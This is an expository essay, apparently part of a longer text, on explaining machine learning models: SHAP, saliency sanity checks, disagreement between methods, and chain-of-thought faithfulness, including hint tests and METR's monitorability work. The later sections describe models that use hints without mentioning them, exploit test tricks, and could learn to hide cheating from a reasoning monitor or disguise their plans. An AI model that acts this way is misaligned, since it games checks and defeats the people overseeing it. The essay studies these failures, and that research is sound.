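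$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Twenty features have about a million subsets, so software usually samples them.

This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) summarises:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total payoff.
- Symmetry: players who always contribute the same get the same credit.
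- Dummy: a player who never contributes gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one payoff is a weighted sum of two others, so are its credits.

The axioms do not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. Suppose a model's output is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model ignores. Both have a mean of 0 in the data and a value of 1 for the current patient. Interventional SHAP fills in an unknown feature with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features' values. Conditional SHAP uses only values that occur together with the known features' values.

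| Known features | $v$, interventional | $v$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. A conditional calculation infers that $x_1$ must also be 1, while an interventional one lets $x_1$ vary around 0. With two features, the formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

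Interventional SHAP therefore gives $x_1$ a credit of ½ + ½ = 1 and $x_2$ nothing. Conditional SHAP gives $x_1$ ½ + 0 = ½ and $x_2$ the other ½. Each method satisfies the Shapley axioms for its own value function $v$. Conditional SHAP can credit $x_2$, even though the model doesn't use it, because learning $x_2$ changes the expected output. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) therefore separates axioms about the game from axioms about the model and the data.

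According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), interventional SHAP measures how forcing a feature to its baseline value would change the prediction, while conditional SHAP measures how observing the feature changes the expected prediction. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between them depends on the application. They found that one worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

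Someone checking whether a classifier uses the hospital's markings needs interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP would split the credit equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$ whether the model used only $x_1$, only $x_2$ or their average, because all three models produce the same output for every real patient. Interventional SHAP can distinguish these models only by running them on impossible patients, such as one with $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$. Critics object to this because a model's output far from its training data may be arbitrary.

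Copied features also cause problems when developers retrain a model, because the network might rely more on $x_1$ after one training run and more on $x_2$ after the next. A faithful ranking of the features would change between these runs, so it would not be stable. A ranking that left the two features unordered could stay the same, but it would be incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in such cases.

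### Testing an explanation by changing the input or the network

Since nobody has a list of the network's true reasons, researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They can delete the features that the explanation ranks as most important and check whether the network's score drops more than after random deletions. But an X-ray with black squares is unlike any training image, and the score may drop for that reason alone. To avoid this problem, a test called remove and retrain deletes the features from the training data as well and trains a new network. However, if a deleted feature has a duplicate, the new network can use the duplicate and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation of the original network fails the test.

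In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network itself, replacing its trained weights with random numbers one layer after another from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when no trained weights remained. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training data.

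After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative credits bore almost no relation to the original. A viewer could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label.

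*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the images and the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A failed check on ordinary photographs is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

Passing the 2018 check also proves little, because it establishes only that the maps depend on the network's weights. A program that used the weights to generate a random pattern would pass, since new weights would give a new pattern. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nonetheless applied the check to a newer network and took the large change in its maps as a sign that they show "what the model sees".

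### When methods disagree

A user who doubts one explanation method may try another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news texts and photographs.

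In one test, a network predicted defendants' COMPAS risk category from seven features. Ten of the fifteen pairs of attribution methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which five features mattered most, but this is weak evidence of agreement because any two sets of five out of seven share at least three. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation on single pixels (0.001).

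Some of this disagreement is harmless. If a score is $2x_1 + x_2$, and a patient has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$, the gradient ranks $x_1$ first because the score is more sensitive to it. Multiplying the gradient by the input ranks $x_2$ first because $x_2$ contributes 10 of the 12 points. Both rankings are correct. For a linear score, SmoothGrad gives the same result as the gradient, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result as gradient times input. In the tabular experiments, the two methods in each pair consistently agreed, while methods from different pairs consistently disagreed.

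Users need to know which question each method answers, and many apparently do not. In 86% of responses to an online study by Krishna and colleagues, people either settled disagreements between methods by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would make the results less confusing, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

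### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether credits can show how a model would respond to a change in one feature. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from body temperature alone. The predicted risk is 0.2 at a baseline of 37 °C and 0.7 at the patient's 39 °C, so temperature gets a credit of 0.5. The predicted risk might still be rising at 39 °C, or it might have peaked at 38.5 °C and be falling. The credit is 0.5 in both cases, so a physician can't tell from it whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the predicted risk.

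The theorem generalises this example under four conditions:

- The credits add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline data.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.
- The baseline data include values outside the small range that the question is about.
- The model can take almost any shape outside that range, as a neural network of moderate size can.

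SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions, though the proof covers only the interventional version of SHAP. Let sensitivity and specificity be the user's worst-case chances of recognising each of two behaviours, such as rising and falling risk. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the credits are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Linear models do not meet the fourth condition, so interventional SHAP could give the right answer about the copied feature.

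This is a worst-case result, and feature attribution might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image test was unusually severe because it tested attributions for single pixels, while people who read heatmaps usually look at whole regions.

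The researchers instead propose changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the score can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the score by at least 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect for one feature at least 92% of the time, without false alarms. Reaching 90% for ten pixels together takes roughly 20,000 trials. Direct testing is therefore practical for checking a suspected hospital label, but much less so for searching through every combination of pixels.

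### Finding an unknown shortcut

Rudin points out that Zech and colleagues' network responded to the word "portable" on some X-rays. She claims that even a black box with added explanations would have revealed this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that kind of claim in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to all training images of one class. They kept the networks that switched to this class more than 85% of the time when the signal was added to other images.

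Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. But they also highlighted it, somewhat less strongly, for networks that did not rely on it, and they could not highlight it in test images that lacked it. No method reliably exposed the blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

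| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much the output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Without a warning, every explanation lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is a neutral answer. The influential images also lowered the rating of the sound model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the shortcut model.

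*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its method compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, and a measurable difference shows that the explanations contain information about it. However, a hospital has only one model and may not know what explanations from a sound model would look like.

Some shortcuts can't appear in a map of the test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained with a coloured patch added to its images of sheep. The network often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not highlight the cause of these errors because the cause was the patch's absence. Tracing the output back to the training images revealed the patch.

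*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes another approach, SpRAy, which groups the maps for many images by similarity. A group of maps that all highlight the same corner could alert a developer to a tag nobody had suspected.

*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for shortcuts by examining their behaviour. For example, a classifier of film reviews may have learned that a famous director's name means a good review. The method takes negative reviews that contain the name and checks whether the classifier calls them positive more often than it does a control group of negative reviews without the name. If it errs on 60 of 200 reviews with the name and 20 of 200 controls, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reviews of famous directors' films might also be harder to classify, so the method then alters the texts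 to test whether the name causes the errors. This is much closer to the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend than to dividing credit among features.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using models that people can follow from input to output. Her argument concerns high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, where the harm from a serious error outweighs the extra work of building such a model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts these decisions with low-stakes uses such as online advertising.

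Her next premise is that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model completely, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches 90% of the time, users can't tell which cases belong to the other 10%. This is a strong point against simple models that imitate complex ones, but it doesn't apply to every explanation, because a statement can be true without being complete. For example, "Removing the hospital tag lowers this score by 0.4" could be correct and still leave most of the network unexplained.

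Rudin adds that even a correct explanation may leave out important information. In one of her examples, a photograph's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show which regions the network used but not how it used them.

The argument also requires interpretable models to be accurate enough. Rudin says that with structured data and meaningful features, they are often as accurate as complex ones. Her main example is a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences, which predicted arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more inputs. But COMPAS was not built with machine learning, and she suspects that people could understand it if its owner published it, so the comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complex learned models. Interpretable models also did as well as black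 boxes in a credit-scoring competition, which is more relevant evidence.

She argues that this might happen often because a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy. The larger this collection, known as a Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. She suspects this but does not claim to have proved it, and finding the simple model can take a lot of computation.

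The main reply is that deep networks are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues note, especially where the raw data are pixels or words, since a rule about a single pixel would be easy to read but almost useless. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes prototype networks in response. To identify a sparrow, such a network compares parts of the photograph with typical heads, throats and feathers from its training images, then adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built from. However, a deep network still calculates each similarity, so the user learns that two throats count as alike but not why. None of Rudin's examples is a model that writes text, and it is hard to imagine a list of rules that could do what a chatbot does.

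Chest X-rays are a difficult case because the stakes are high and the inputs are images. The hospital would have good reason to prefer a prototype network that found as many cases of pneumonia as an ordinary one, but if it missed more, more patients would go undiagnosed in exchange for a clearer explanation. Rudin's more modest policy proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so the hospital could at least see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing one.

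## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

A language model that writes a chain of thought seems to explain its own answer without a separate method such as SHAP, and many researchers use the chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

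There is a good reason to expect such text to be faithful, because everything the model has written is part of the input from which it computes its answer. In symbols, the model draws its answer $a$ from

$$p_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ is the reasoning written so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights. But $x$ stays in the input too, so an X-ray can affect the diagnosis directly as well as through the text. The network may have settled on pneumonia while processing the image, then written a description to suit. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, call this post-hoc reasoning, meaning steps that justify an answer the model had already reached.

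### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Researchers can test how much the answer depends on the text by changing $c$ and keeping $x$ the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model had to work out what percentage of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and correctly chose 7.2%.

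In the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the model already chooses 7.2% after one sentence, the remaining sentences do not determine its answer. In the second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

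The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The last two columns show the average share of answers that changed, over all the points where the researchers cut or altered the text. (ARC Easy is a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.)

| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
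| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers hardly depended on its written reasoning for easy science questions, but depended on it heavily for algebra. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so reasoning can influence answers without making them much more accurate.

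Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning helped for some reason other than its content. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording it made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit probably did not come from information encoded in the model's choice of words.

These tests measure only whether the text affects the answer. Text can be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, without affecting that answer. A model might work out that 7 + 8 is 15 before writing anything and then accurately describe how it added the numbers. Cutting the description would not change the answer. For the same reason, the finding that larger models' answers depended less on the text on most tasks is hard to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*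 notes that, within the one family of models tested, a model with 13 billion parameters appeared more faithful than both smaller and larger ones. A more capable model can answer more questions without writing anything, so its answers will change less often when researchers cut the text, however accurate the text is.

### Planting a hint

A hint test looks for influences on a model's answer that its written reasoning leaves out. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a grader checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

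Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with cues such as worked examples in which the same option was always correct. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the experiment compares similar cases in which the reasoning leaves out the cue but the answers differ, so something in the question must affect the answer without going through the written reasoning.

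In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, all released by early 2026. Each of 498 questions came with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer after a hint in words. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to two graders.

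| Hint | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word patterns and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

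By Claude Sonnet 4's grades, models least often acknowledged hints that applied social pressure, such as the professor's opinion and their own supposed earlier answer. Young had expected them to acknowledge inconspicuous hints, such as the data tags, least often. Young also cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint is therefore a poor guide to how often it acknowledges another.

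### How the grader changes the rate

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of grading models' written reasoning. The simplest searches the reasoning for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second runs the same search and passes any text without a match to a panel of three language models, which decides by majority. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the answer depends on the hint in every text. Two of these graders differ by 43 points on the professor hint, although they graded the same texts.

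| Model | Word patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% |
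| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the second method and seventh under the third. Much of the difference comes from texts that mention the professor's opinion without relying on it. A model might note that the professor favours C, work through the chemistry "independently", and arrive at C. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 may not. On the professor hint, only the second method accepted 883 of the texts, and only Claude Sonnet 4 accepted another 2.

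Young concludes that a faithfulness rate is partly a property of the grader. But the graders are measuring two different things. Whether a text mentions the professor is a matter of fact that a careful reader can settle. Whether the answer depended on the professor in the way the text implies is also a matter of fact, but it takes an experiment on the model to establish, and none of the three graders ran one. Young checked the graders only against each other, without labels from people, so the study cannot show which came closest. (The published rates for word patterns also conflict. Broken down by hint, they imply about 82% overall instead of 74.4%.)

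Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues and 74.8% with Young's Claude Sonnet 4 grader, but Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the two studies. In Young's data, model size explained little of the difference in scores. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have the same number of parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young attributes such gaps to training, which is plausible, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

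These rates concern the reasoning, which a product may hide from its users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the reasoning and final answers in 10,506 cases for hint-related keywords. They appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of the 819 final answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained one. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has little room for reasons, so Young's description of this as information that models know but leave out may be too strong. The keywords also included "consistent" and "evaluation", which are common in long reasoning of any kind. Still, a person who sees only the final answer would usually get no sign of the hint.

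### Whether leaving out the hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network performs a vast number of operations at once, so any short description must leave most of them out. An explanation could therefore omit the professor but still report other things that influenced the answer.

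They ran hint tests on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every setting, at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then gave the failed explanations two more tests. In one, they replaced the whole explanation with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to unlearn a single step of the reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed when it answered without writing out its reasoning. For some models, more than half of the failed explanations passed one of these tests.

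The result shows that a model's written reasoning can contribute to its answer without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead the model to recall only the facts in favour of C, and those facts might then lead it to answer C. A physician who reads such an explanation learns the facts but not why the model selected them. She cannot tell from it whether the model would have given the same answer without the professor's opinion, even though every sentence contributed to the answer.

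Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many explanations were merely incomplete. But if each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time, and most users read only one. When the hints were in data tags or were black squares next to the suggested option, writing more explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention.

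### Whether reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it

The hints in these tests are so simple that a model does not need to write about them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025, argues that the results are therefore weak evidence about behaviour that requires complicated thought. If a model can work something out only by writing, and it gets the right result, some form of the working must be in the text.

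To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an exchange of emails about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to the emails, the target answer is 4 more than the pasta's original length in inches, so the clue points to 15. METR measured how often a model could solve each clue without writing any reasoning. The model could almost always do so for the simple hints that Anthropic had used, including the professor's opinion.

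METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model being tested had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a lucky guess was very unlikely, and a model that got a problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

Whether the written reasoning counted as faithful depended on the definition. A strict definition required it to acknowledge the clue, which the models did not do reliably even when the clues were difficult. A relaxed definition required it only to show every major step. For the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", reasoning that attributed the numbers to a dream could still pass if it multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly failed to meet the relaxed definition.

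Part of this result is true by construction, because the experiment kept only clues that the models couldn't solve without written reasoning. The result also shows that another language model could follow the steps, which wasn't guaranteed, since the models might have written them in a form that no reader would recognise. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it acknowledges that the prompt might have made them mention the clues more often.

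*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, September 2026) provides a partial test of the argument on ordinary tasks. Jia and Mu took questions a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. For each task, the table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, followed by the model's normal accuracy.

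| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9%, accuracy 86.5% | 22.3%, accuracy 74.8% | 40.9%, accuracy 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4%, accuracy 55.3% | 62.8%, accuracy 40.8% | 65.5%, accuracy 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1%, accuracy 38.5% | 2.7%, accuracy 52.4% | 16.8%, accuracy 20.2% |

For Gemma and Llama, the corrupted step did more damage on tasks the model found harder. Differences in the type of corruption used for each task don't fully explain this. When the researchers changed a number in the reasoning, Gemma went wrong 3.9% of the time on school mathematics and 64.5% of the time on multi-step arithmetic. Among exam subjects with the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The automatic labels overstated the damage on hard reasoning.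 In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the corrupted step in 24% of those cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the three tasks was the same with either set of labels.

This fits the idea that models depend more on their text when a task is hard for them. The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, fits less well because it had the lowest accuracy on school mathematics but rarely went wrong after a corrupted step. It was trained to reason at length, and such models often check their work, for example by noticing that the problem gave a 3 where the text has a 7. They write these checks in the chain of thought, so a model can resist a false step and still need that text.

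Jia and Mu go further and claim that on easy tasks a model ignores its own reasoning, so the text is uninformative. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the model keeps writing after the corrupted step and may work out the correct answer in the new sentences. It could ignore the one false sentence and still use the rest of the text. Jia and Mu also point out that their method doesn't show whether the text reflects the computation inside the network, which METR's argument doesn't settle either. All three models they tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters, far fewer than METR's models.

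### Which steps readers would pick

Even if the text as a whole determines the answer, a reader may misjudge which parts did so. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in mathematical reasoning by small Qwen3 models. They had the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

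$$A = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text with the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before the step})$$

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have misread the problem, and later that it might have placed point A wrongly. Both sentences begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and look equally important. The first had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

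Only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues then had other language models identify these steps from the text alone. The best model did better than chance, but its score was about one-ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for this task helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps it ranked highest actually mattered, compared with only 8% to 16% in correct solutions.

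The readers in this study were language models, but *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), whose title states its conclusion, gave people a similar task. In one example, a model calculates how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints on each of three days. Participants saw the model's reasoning up to a certain sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences that sentence depended on, meaning the one whose removal would have led the model to write something else.

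A step with a low value of $A$ can still be necessary, however. If a model always multiplies two long numbers correctly when it writes out the steps, it is certain from the start to reach the answer, so every line has an $A$ of zero. Yet it might fail without those lines, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who marks one of them as important therefore isn't making a mistake. The measure finds the turning points in a solution, which are hard to see in the text.

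Expert labels of faithfulness are hard to interpret because the experts can see only the text. Shen and colleagues had two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought and look for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or one-sided justifications. The experts labelled the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers, or 23%. They agreed closely with each other, but a skipped step may mean that the model did something it didn't report, or just that it wrote concisely.

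### Predicting behaviour from the text

A developer who wants to catch a model cheating may not need a complete explanation. Monitorability is how well the model's written reasoning lets an observer predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it exploited a test. The text about a dream was unfaithful by the strict definition, but an observer who noticed that 8 times 2 appeared suddenly could still infer that the model had used a clue. By contrast, Young cites a 2025 study by Meek and colleagues in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

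METR measured monitorability directly by asking a language model to decide whether a solver had used a clue to a mathematics problem. The language model saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. Even when the clues were so simple that no written reasoning was necessary, it caught 99% on average, so written reasoning can reveal the use of a clue without explicitly acknowledging it.

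If misconduct were rare, most alarms would be false, as can happen when screening for a rare disease. If 1% of runs involved cheating, only about one alarm in five would be correct. That might be acceptable if people reviewed every alarm, but not if software shut down every flagged run.

METR's models date from 2025, and monitorability can change from one model to the next. OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

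### How training can make the text less informative

Rewarding a model only for its final answer does not directly keep its reasoning readable. Young gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first imitating written solutions. Its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. Rewarding outcomes can also teach a model to exploit something without mentioning it. According to Young, when Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models in settings where using a hint earned reward, the models used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

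Developers might respond by penalising bad reasoning. Suppose, as in the earlier example of reward gaming, that a coding model's honest programs pass the tests 40% of the time and a trick passes 90% of the time. A monitor reads the reasoning and subtracts one point whenever the text mentions the trick. On average, honest work scores 0.4, using the trick and mentioning it scores −0.1, and using the trick without mentioning it scores 0.9. Training therefore favours using the trick without mentioning it. The monitor would no longer raise alarms, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

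The necessity argument suggests a limit to this effect. If the trick takes so much planning that it works only 30% of the time when the model doesn't write the plan down, honest work earns more reward than cheating without a written plan. But the model might also learn to write the plan in innocent-looking words. Lanham and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on human preferences could push a model to disguise reasoning that raters dislike. They found no sign of this in their rewording test, but the model they used had not had the long training in reasoning that current models receive. Repeating the test after such training would be a direct check for disguised plans.

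Training can influence a model's written reasoning even without a penalty. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who judge models by hint tests may train them to mention hints. A model could learn to mention every professor's opinion in its input, whether or not the opinion affected its answer. This would raise its score without making its explanations more accurate.

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding a model when its description of itself matches its behaviour across several inputs. If a model claims that it would have chosen C without the professor's opinion, software can remove the opinion, run the question again and reward the model only if it still chooses C. This tests the claim by experiment, which a grader who reads a single text cannot do. However, the method covers only claims that someone can turn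 into a second question, and the model could also earn the reward by changing its behaviour to match a false description. Pres and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which training for consistency made models more likely to agree with the user.

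## What can be read from a model's internal computation

A model's written reasoning can leave out part of the computation behind its answer, so some researchers study that computation directly. Anyone with the weights can record every number a network produces while it answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what those numbers represent and how they lead to the output. Most of the evidence comes from language models that Anthropic and Google released between late 2024 and early 2026, which newer models have replaced.

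### Why neurons rarely have one meaning

A neuron is a unit inside the network that outputs one number. Labeling each neuron with what it represents seldom works, because a typical neuron responds to many things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It therefore represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons and uses each neuron in many patterns.

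Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way. Suppose a text about Texas produces the outputs (1, 0), a text about addition produces (−0.5, 0.87), and a text about fever produces (−0.5, −0.87). Plotted as arrows, these outputs are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so no single label fits it. Software can still identify the concept by measuring how far the outputs point along each arrow. For the Texas text, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only Texas scores above zero. If a text concerns both Texas and addition, each scores 0.5, half its true strength. If it concerns all three, the outputs cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

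### Splitting activity into features

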